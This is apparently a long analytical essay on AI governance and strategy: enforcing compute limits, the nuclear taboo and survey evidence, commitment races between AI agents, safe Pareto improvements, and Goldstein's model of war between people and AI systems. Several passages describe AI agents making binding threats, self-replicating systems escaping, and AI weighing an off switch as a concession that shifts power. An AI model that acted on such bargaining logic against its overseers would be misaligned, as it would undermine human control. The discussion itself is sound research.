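Suppose each state gets 5 if both respect a limit. A state that crosses it gets 6 if its rival does not notice, and 2 if the rival notices and resumes the race. If the chance of detection is v, crossing is worth an average of 6(1 − v) + 2v, or 6 − 4v. Respecting the limit is better whenever v is above 25%, so even mediocre inspections would be enough. Now suppose that crossing unnoticed would give the state overwhelming power, worth 50. Crossing is then worth 50 − 48v, so respecting the limit is better only if v exceeds about 94%. The limit is equally clear in both cases, but the second requires almost perfect inspections.

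The threat of retaliation gave the wartime limits some enforcement. Germany and the Allies would have known within hours if the other side had used gas, and each could have replied in kind. A secret training run could stay hidden for months, and a rival that found it too late might have no useful reply. Companies have also set thresholds for themselves, but they still need some reason to stop when they reach them.

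A sharp line makes enforcement easier. If inspectors find a training run of 10²⁵ operations where the limit is 10²⁴, the offender cannot plausibly call it a matter of interpretation, and the other side has less excuse for ignoring the violation. But the rivals still need a way to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

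Most of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore concerns enforcement. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written, on-site approval for every training run above 10²² operations. States would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters to declared sites, and intelligence agencies would keep looking for hidden clusters. Members could respond to open defiance first with sanctions and then by disrupting the offender's project. Gathering the chips in known places would make disruption easier, whereas advocates of resilience recommend dispersing them.

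Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that abandoned the agreement could move quickly because the chips would still exist, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take it a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They also concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to sign.

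## The view that restraint can become a taboo

Rivals sometimes respect a limit without signing an agreement. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the nuclear powers have never agreed to a general ban on their use. Schelling thought this restraint grew stronger the longer it lasted. Some writers on AI hope people could develop a similar aversion to certain uses of AI, even without a treaty.

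### Sixty years without nuclear use

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote in the New York Times that nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed to think the claim extravagant, and he wanted to know why Snow had been wrong.

Some American leaders had not wanted the restraint. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and said the government must somehow remove the taboo. Later that year Eisenhower approved a policy that nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions" in wartime. Schelling doubted that such statements could achieve much, because an announcement by a government cannot abolish a convention that exists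 in other people's minds.

By 1964 President Johnson was saying that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling was struck by the number, since Johnson was treating the years of non-use as an investment that a single explosion could wipe out. Each further year therefore added to what would be lost if the weapons were used, and Schelling called the tradition "an asset to be treasured".

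Schelling thought the line had held because it separated all nuclear weapons from all others. Some military planners thought the smallest ones should be exempt from the stigma, but their opponents feared that any exception would blur the line. They made the same argument against the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings. They worried that governments might be more tempted to use it because it seemed milder.

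The aversion even spread to peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. Arms controllers opposed using them to dig canals and harbours because this would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, and Schelling saw experts unanimously dismiss the idea without arguing against it.

The Soviet Union took part in the restraint while denying that it did. Throughout the 1960s it officially maintained that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. NATO was building up its conventional forces too. Schelling considered this unwritten exchange one of the most important arms agreements of the Cold War.

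### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

Political scientists disagree about why leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that they came to see nuclear use as morally wrong and as something a civilised country does not do. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a weaker restraint, based largely on leaders' concern for their country's reputation and for the precedent they would set. A simpler explanation is that fear of retaliation deterred them.

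Suppose a general wants to use a nuclear weapon to rescue a trapped army, and the president values the rescue at 20 units. If the enemy cannot retaliate, deterrence gives the president no reason to refuse. He will still refuse if he thinks that ending the tradition of not using nuclear weapons would do his country 30 units of harm, but he would agree if the rescue were worth 40. A president who felt bound by a taboo would refuse in both cases, and his staff might never have suggested using the weapon.

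| Explanation | Where restraint should be weakest | Likely effect of a single use |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Against enemies with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector | Depends on whether anyone retaliates |
| Tradition | Where the military gain is large and other countries would excuse the attack | Later users pay a smaller price |
| Taboo | Among leaders who do not share the moral feeling | Revulsion might renew the taboo |

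Schelling accepted that fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. But in the other cases he discussed, including Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, the possible target had no nuclear weapons. Korea is a doubtful example, because China's ally, the Soviet Union, had tested its first bomb in 1949. Afghanistan is a better example, because the Soviet Union lost a humiliating war there to guerrillas who could not retaliate, and Schelling never heard anyone discuss whether it might use nuclear weapons. A taboo would explain that silence, although scattered guerrillas also make a poor target for a nuclear bomb.

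Dulles fits Paul's explanation better. He felt no revulsion himself, but he had to consider allies and voters who did. A leader who has no moral objection may therefore still hold back, because violating a taboo that others hold could damage the leader's reputation.

Schelling did not claim to know whether the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could survive being broken. People might recoil as they did from Hiroshima. But if a government used a few small nuclear weapons successfully and spared civilians, later leaders might conclude that they had been giving up a useful weapon for nothing.

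### Survey experiments on nuclear use

If most people felt a taboo, they should reject nuclear weapons even when those weapons would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) asked Americans about nuclear and conventional strikes and varied how well each would destroy an important target. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose sharply when they had a military advantage. Most people who opposed using them seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

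In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) modelled a scenario on President Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, as Preble (2017) describes it in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The United States can either invade, losing about 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war.

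*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate between Sagan and Valentino and their critics, reports that about 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When the strike used conventional weapons and killed just as many people, 67% preferred it. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people objected to nuclear weapons as such.

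Most respondents did not prefer a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians. Yet Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60% would approve of one. People may back a president's decision they would not have made themselves. Some also seem to have wanted revenge. In another version, respondents could end the war with a deal that let Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, remain as a spiritual leader without political power. Preble reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% the nuclear strike.

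In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key part of the survey with different wording and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose doing so in a real war. Carpenter told her university, UMass Amherst, that the phrasing of a question or story can get people to say almost anything, so she and Montgomery had used "the most neutral question possible".

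The largest recent experiment suggests that the number of American soldiers at risk matters a great deal. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran scenario that differed in how many troops would die if the ground war continued.

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Prefer a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | Prefer a nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians |
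|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than 20% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike. This looks more like people weighing consequences than obeying a taboo, though they gave foreign lives very little weight. Those who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who favoured it least.

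Slovic and colleagues then offered everyone both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for using nuclear weapons rose, because some who had rejected the larger attack accepted the smaller one. Opponents of the neutron bomb had feared that a less terrible nuclear weapon would tempt people to use it in this way. Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%.

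Evidence from other countries is also discouraging. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, compared the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that support for nuclear strikes depended on how effective the strikes were and fell as civilian deaths rose. Paul's explanation requires leaders who care about their country's reputation to expect disapproval abroad. Schwartz (2024) notes that American officials did expect it in 1950. In NSC 68, an influential policy paper, they predicted that foreigners would be more likely than Americans to doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just.

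Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found that people were at least as willing to support a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country as one by their own. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by foreign countries. The hypothetical targets had no nuclear weapons. If these answers reflect real attitudes, leaders may have overestimated how much a nuclear attack would damage their reputation among friendly countries.

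The results are mixed. When other researchers compared many types of weapon, respondents ranked nuclear weapons last, below chemical and biological ones. They often chose a less effective or deadlier operation if it used a weapon they found more acceptable. The aversion is therefore real, but many people abandon it when enough of their own soldiers are at risk.

### Voters and leaders

Voters do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so these surveys cannot show whether leaders feel a taboo. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post on the first experiment, points out that almost nobody in Washington was seriously proposing to use nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. Fifty years earlier, some policymakers had thought preventive nuclear war a good option. Officials' training and their contact with allies and military planners may have given them a taboo that much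 of the public lacks.

The surveys weaken the idea that the public would stop a leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so if the taboo exists mainly among officials, it depends heavily on whether the president shares it or at least fears the reaction of those who do. Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and public opinion might change once people saw pictures of the dead, but by then the tradition would already be broken.

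### The case for a taboo on some uses of AI

Predictions that nobody can stop the race to AGI resemble Snow's prediction of nuclear war in treating disaster as the inevitable result of competition. Advanced AI is expensive, so only a few states and large companies can build it. They depend to some extent on voters, shareholders and regulators, many of whom already distrust the technology. If these states and companies could agree that certain acts were simply out of bounds, each year of restraint might make the next easier.

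Schelling's history supports this argument more strongly than the surveys do. The nuclear taboo grew while powerful officials were trying to get rid of it, and the Soviet Union helped maintain it without admitting it existed. It also came to cover explosions that would have harmed nobody. People might similarly accept a rule against some harmless uses of AI because exceptions would weaken the rule.

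Supporters still have to say what the rule would cover. One suggestion is very large AI models, because even an outsider can ask how big a model is. But the nuclear taboo worked because it covered every nuclear weapon, however small, while a rule against large models would leave people to argue over what counts as large.

The three acts below are better candidates, and the table compares them with nuclear use.

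| Act | Clear difference in kind | Visible to others | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding a nuclear weapon in war | Yes | Immediately | Yes |
| Letting AI order a nuclear launch | Fairly clear | Hardly, before a launch | Yes |
| Releasing an AI system that copies itself | Fairly clear | Perhaps only after it has spread | Yes |
| Fully automating AI development | No: automation comes in degrees | Hardly, from outside the company | No: partial automation is routine |

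### Use, development and accidents

The nuclear taboo covers using the weapons, not owning them. Nine states have nuclear arsenals, and the taboo has not made any of them disarm. Governments relied on a treaty, inspections and pressure to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for a taboo on automated AI development, because building the system might be dangerous even before anyone uses it. A ban on building it would have more in common with the Non-Proliferation Treaty than with the tradition of non-use that Schelling admired.

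Everyday use would also work against a taboo on AI. A president can serve a whole term without anyone proposing a nuclear strike, but AI companies use their models to write software every day. People can't build up "19 peril-filled years" of refraining from an act they already partly perform.

Releasing a self-replicating system is easier to condemn, since few governments or companies have a reason to do it deliberately. But a taboo restrains deliberate choices, and such a system might escape by mistake. The taboo would then have to cover the earlier careless act, such as testing the system on a computer connected to the internet, which is common and much harder to recognise as forbidden.

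AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules more often result from a crisis than from foresight. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. They want governments to draft treaties with agreed red lines now, so that the treaties are ready when an AI crisis makes action possible.

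These examples are more encouraging for regulation than for a taboo. After Chernobyl, governments made reactors safer and went on using them. An AI accident might likewise lead to better safety rules while everyone continues to use the technology. People are more likely to form a taboo against a deliberate act that they can easily recognise if it happens again.

The nuclear taboo developed slowly, even after Hiroshima. Preble cites a November 1945 poll in which 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7% wished the United States had quickly used many more. By 2015 the figures were 28.5% and 2.9%. If an aversion to some use of AI took as long to develop, it might come too late to affect a race that could be over within years.

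### Pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

Letting AI order a nuclear launch is the use of AI that comes closest to meeting the conditions that supported the nuclear taboo. The act is rare, most people can grasp the danger without technical knowledge, and some of the horror they already feel about nuclear weapons extends to it. In some simulated crises, AI models have chosen nuclear strikes. A rule that only a person may give the order would be simple and would still allow other uses of AI.

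Several governments have already made such pledges. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The later agreement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting concerned military decisions in general.

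The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could keep it while relying on AI to detect an attack and recommend a response. The American promise of 2022 is stronger because it also covers the information on which the president acts, but outsiders can hardly check what happens inside a nuclear command centre. Other states might never learn that a rival had given a computer the power to launch, whereas they would notice a nuclear explosion within minutes.

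Leaders also sacrifice little by making these pledges at present, since they have little wish to give up their most important decision. That might change if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to let its forces retaliate even then, though officers reportedly remained part of the launch process.

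Still, an early promise may be worth having because nobody yet badly wants to break it. Schelling did not recall American officials or the public giving much thought to building a tradition of non-use during the Korean War. He later supported a treaty banning all nuclear tests because ratification by nearly 200 nations would strengthen the feeling against nuclear weapons. A wider pledge on human control could do the same for AI. Governments could make the pledge more convincing by spending money on restraint, as the Soviet Union did with its conventional aircraft. They could pay for command posts and weapons that would survive an attack long enough for people to decide how to respond. A government that meant to leave the decision to a computer would have less reason to buy them.

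## The view that AI agents will race to commit first

A government that hands a decision to a computer may also hand over the bargaining around it. AI systems could come to settle lawsuits, divide up computing power or negotiate between rival national AGI projects. Schelling was struck by how hard it is for people and nations to commit themselves. It might be easy for AI systems, and some researchers worry that these systems would therefore commit themselves too soon.

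*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a contest in which each agent tries to bind itself before the others do. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added a year later that the problem was among the most important to think about.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation normally protects such agents, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money because giving in once would invite more bullying. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

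Suppose two agents, A and B, face Schelling's $100 question, in which each demands a share of $100 and both get nothing if their demands exceed the total. Most of Schelling's respondents claimed half. But if A binds itself to demanding $60, and B learns this before choosing, the most B can get is $40. B demands $40, and A gets $10 more than an even split by committing first. If both bind themselves to demanding $60 before either learns of the other's commitment, both get nothing.

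Let p be the chance that B is committing to 60 at the same time. Committing is worth 60(1 − p) to A. If A waits instead, it gets 40 when B has committed and 50 when B has not, so waiting is worth 40p + 50(1 − p). Committing is better as long as p is below 20%. If the agents can commit to 90 instead of 60, the threshold rises to 80%, because an agent will take a greater risk when it can gain more by going first. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits to 90 with probability 80%. Both commit 64% of the time and get nothing, which brings their average down to 18 each.

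Real agents might do worse than this, because they could misjudge how likely their rivals are to commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore does not assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium.

A's commitment cannot influence B until B learns of it, even if A made it years ago, so by going "first" Kokotajlo does not mean earlier by the clock. Knowing less can therefore be an advantage, as it was for Schelling's bargainer who was known to be out of reach. If B cannot find out what A has done, A has no reason to bind itself to 60, since B will ask for 50 anyway and both will get nothing. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can deliberately avoid learning of the other's commitments until it can make a better commitment of its own. But the other agent can do the same, and both may end up with incompatible demands.

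Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies and only later discover that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives, which are two standard mathematical accounts of a reasonable bargain.

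Different rules for fair division can conflict. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule picks the division in which the product of their gains is largest, which is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to fighting for its 67 and B for its 50, they will fight, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

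### How AI bargainers might differ from people

Kokotajlo argues that people seldom fight to the death over how to divide something partly because they cannot bind themselves to carry out their threats, so AI systems may not avoid such fights as well as people do. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but could not make the threat credible. An AI system might only need to change its code to make such a threat credible.

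Several such differences matter to the argument, but most depend on abilities that current systems lack or have only in part.

| Difference from people | Present systems | What the theory assumes of later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Developers can inspect a model's parameters but cannot reliably predict its behaviour from them | Agents can check how a rival would respond to each demand |
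| Self-modification | Developers can retrain a model but cannot guarantee the result | An agent can reliably change its own goals or bind a successor |
| Copying | Anyone with the parameters can copy a model exactly | A rival can run a copy to see what the original would do |
| Speed | Models already do many tasks much faster than people | Agents can make binding commitments before anyone can step in |
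| Reasoning about strangers | Models can discuss the idea | Agents can predict the choices of others they have never met |

Even agents that can never communicate might race to commit. They might influence each other if each can predict the other accurately, perhaps by simulating it. Some researchers call deals made this way acausal trade. An agent that others can predict cannot bluff, and it gains if they predict that it will never yield, so it has a reason to commit before it thinks about them. Kokotajlo is unsure whether acausal trade is possible, and much of his worry about the race depends on its being possible.

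The theory depends just as much on agents being able to read each other's code, which is far from present reality. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that training produces AI systems that follow strategies nobody wrote down and behave unpredictably in new settings. A rival who obtained such a system's parameters could test a copy, but could not be sure the original would act the same way when it mattered.

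The agents in Kokotajlo's argument also care only about consequences. A system trained on human writing might have absorbed enough of the human sense of fairness to refuse a bad offer even when accepting would leave it better off, and threats would then be less rewarding. Experiments can show how today's models bargain, but not how later systems would use ways to commit themselves that do not yet exist.

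### Programs that read one another

AI systems that could read each other's code might also be able to cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

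Programs like these solve the problem of cheating, but they do not settle how to divide 100. A program could demand 60 if its opponent will accept 40, and demand everything otherwise. The opponent can then do no better than accept 40. But programs that demand 50 or 90 in the same way are just as stable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the game of dividing 100, that guaranteed amount is zero. The players still have to choose among the equilibria, and each prefers a different one.

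An agent might try to avoid disaster by making its commitment conditional. It could demand 60 unless it finds that the other agent has already made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, doubts that this would be enough. A rival that expects the agent to back down has a reason to make a high demand. An agent that foresees this may decide to keep its commitment rigid, and if both agents reason this way, they again risk making incompatible commitments.

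Updateless decision-making offers a defence against such exploitation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. If that policy was to refuse anything below 50, the agent will refuse 40 even when it knows that its rival has committed to demanding 60. It then gets nothing, but rivals who can predict its refusal may never commit to demanding 60.

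Whether this is wise depends on the rivals. Suppose every rival would demand 60 from an agent known to give in, but a share q of them would ask for only 50 from one known to refuse. Giving in leaves the agent with 40 and refusing leaves it with 50q on average, so refusing is better only if q is above 80%. An agent that becomes updateless early must rely on an early guess about q. Yet Kokotajlo thinks agents would have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. If so, agents would race to adopt a policy meant as a defence against the race.

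### An attempt to dissolve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that agents do not need to rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it does not simulate its rivals before committing. Rivals who know this gain nothing by committing to an outrageous demand, because the agent will not see the demand in time to yield.

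The post also proposed a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, rather than the whole pie, and then another half a percentage point of the other's share for each point by which its own share ends up short of 51%. Both sides end up with 47%. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60% would each keep 20%, whereas they would get nothing in the ordinary demand game. Without the extra penalty, a side that demanded 70% would do no worse against a firm opponent than one that demanded 51%, and would do better against a weak one.

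Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that refuses all threats could do better by making an exception for rivals that bound themselves before they could know about the exception. Those rivals would have bound themselves anyway, so yielding to them avoids a damaging fight without encouraging them. But if enough agents reason this way, a rival that blindly binds itself to a harsh demand wins. The author still thought that graduated penalties might stop a small overlap from ending in disaster.

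This more modest hope resembles Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into small ones. Both sides would still have to adopt compatible penalties before meeting and expect each other's demands to be close.

### Making conflict cheaper

Some researchers have stopped trying to make agents agree and want to limit the damage when they fail to. One idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its original goal. Suppose an AI runs a city's power grid, and its owners design it to dislike the creation of a worthless digital file slightly more than it dislikes a blackout. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten to create the file than to black out the city. If the AI refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, the city would still have power.

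The AI must be as likely to give in to the threat about the file as it would have been to the threat of a blackout. If it gave in less often, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the city, and if it gave in more often, it would be easier to exploit. The blackmailer must also believe that the AI has the surrogate goal, so this remedy again depends on being able to read and verify code.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain and leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with a version of chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, so Player 2 would never choose it without an agreement. But the players can jointly agree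 to use this option to create a surplus, which they share through side payments.

The players still choose "dare" or "swerve", but only as signals, and the agreement determines what happens in the real game. For example, if Player 1 signals "dare" and Player 2 signals "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 gives back 3, leaving Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3. If both signal "dare", a lottery decides the outcome: they crash in the real game with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve.

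The table compares this agreement with one that would only make the crash less harmful.

| | Original game | Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement | Milder crash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Daring pays if the chance that the other dares is below | 17% | 17% | 40% |
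| Average payoff if both choose at random in equilibrium | 2.67 | 3.83 | 2.20 |

A milder crash on its own makes both players worse off in the random equilibrium, because they take more risks and crash more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement avoids this by halving every payoff and adding 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Players who would have dared in the original game should dare in the new one, and each can see that the agreement helps without predicting what the other will do. The appeal of tossing a coin over who swerves does depend on that prediction, because the toss would give each player an average of 3, and a player who expected to win the original game would rather play it for 5.

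CLR gives an example with higher stakes, in which two agents are negotiating over the values of a superintelligence that will succeed them. A demands 50% of the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. In a renegotiated version they make the same demands, but each agrees to fight for control without doomsday devices if they fail to agree and the other has adopted a similar program. If each would lose 100 from the device and 20 from an ordinary fight, they still fail to agree, but each loses 80 less. They could avoid the ordinary fight too by simulating it and honouring the result. CLR compares such arrangements to single combat, in which armies let two champions settle a battle.

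### Whether agents would accept the improvement

An agreement that would help everyone if their behavior stayed the same may also change their behavior. An agent that knows it will never face a doomsday device may raise its demand from 50% to 60%. Its rival, expecting this, may refuse to join the agreement. An agent may also worry that being willing to limit a conflict will make it look weak to rivals that refuse any limit.

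Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the chicken example, different side payments would preserve the same incentives while raising Player 1's average payoff in the random equilibrium to 4.25 and lowering Player 2's to 3.25. Both would do better than the 2.67 each could expect without an agreement, but they would have to bargain over which version to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists higher demands, signals about aggressiveness and this selection problem as the three main obstacles.

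In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) found conditions under which all three obstacles disappear and each agent prefers to renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the trade it likes least. This rules out mutual ruin, although that trade may give the agent very little. The result assumes that the agents commit independently of each other and can verify exactly how their rivals would have responded to other programs. The agents must also believe that rivals who refuse to renegotiate will not bargain harder against those who are willing. CLR thinks the result might hold without independent commitment but has not yet checked this carefully.

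CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and worries mainly that someone will rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval. But if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for that case.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a 2026 agenda with three parts. First, it plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they understand safe Pareto improvements when someone explains them. Second, it will study which early decisions might remove the option of using safe Pareto improvements, and write advice for AI companies. Third, it wants to prepare AI systems to help with the research. Its staff's informal impression so far is that current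 models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. CLR estimated that the work under way in the field amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs.

Training AI systems to delay their commitments could also do harm. CLR warns that it might postpone commitments that would make conflict less likely. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some good deals are possible only while both parties are uncertain. Suppose two cautious agents each have an even chance of getting all of a resource. Both may agree now to share it, but once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to. The danger in a commitment race comes from incompatible demands made in ignorance, but a general rule against early commitment would also block these insurance-like deals.

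### War between people and AI systems

Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would be unable to commit to a peace that both preferred, whereas in a commitment race agents commit too easily. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours and roughly as much power as we have, since a far more powerful system would not need to bargain.

Goldstein uses the political scientist James Fearon's model of war, in which two sides dispute a stock of resources. War destroys some of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 40% of the original stock to each. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is therefore better for both. Goldstein asks why they might fight anyway.

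People and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and people put their chance of victory at 80% while the AI systems put theirs at 60%. People would then expect war to get them 64% of the original total, and the AI systems would expect 48%. These shares add up to 112%, so no division can give both sides what they expect from war. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because test scores are a poor guide to performance in war, nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

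Even if both sides agreed about their chances of winning, AI systems might be growing stronger, and people would then have the same motive for preventive attack as a state that is falling behind its rival. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust the bargain than gradual change does. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. If an AI accepts an off switch, people can use it to extract further concessions, and if people let the AI improve itself even a little, it becomes a stronger opponent in the next dispute.

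A war might also be hard to limit once it began. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both prefer a limited war, but each does better to fight without limits if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Human enemies have found focal points in rivers, coastlines and the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so a rule to spare them would protect only people.

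These problems depend on AI systems being hard to understand, while program equilibrium and renegotiation depend on AI systems being transparent. Both conditions could hold if AI systems learned to verify one another's code before people could. The systems might then make binding agreements with one another that they could not make with people.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities more carefully, capping their growth and designing AI systems to analyse information as people do. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, or giving them physical territory so that both sides would have something recognisable to refrain from attacking. By his own reasoning, though, granting territory could shift power, and people would have to trust the AI systems not to use it as a base for the next war.

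## Whether the first to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, attacking it, or racing with little regard for safety makes sense only if coming second would be close to fatal, or if leaders believe it would be.

Suppose a state values coming first at 100 and losing control of its AI at −100. If it takes care, it has a 5% risk of losing control and otherwise a 50% chance of beating its rival. Cutting corners raises these figures to 10% and 60%. If coming second is worth nothing, cutting corners is slightly better, with an average of 44 against 42.5. If coming second is worth 80, taking care is better, with 80.5 against 73. Cutting corners is the better choice only if coming second is worth less than about 13.

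### How a short lead could become a long one

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a better than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent "wonder weapons" or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In his work on deterrence, Delaney argues that a small lead could grow quickly once one group automated AI research, because each system would help build a better one. The leader could then use its AI to interfere with its rivals' projects and keep them behind.

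Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. By the time its rival automates too, the leader has done 60 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it needs only six months to do the same work. The leader is now much further ahead in ability but still six months ahead in time. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in those six months, including whether it can stop its rival from catching up. The rival could shorten the gap by stealing the leader's research, though it would still need enough chips to run what it stole.

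Many researchers consider such an acceleration possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

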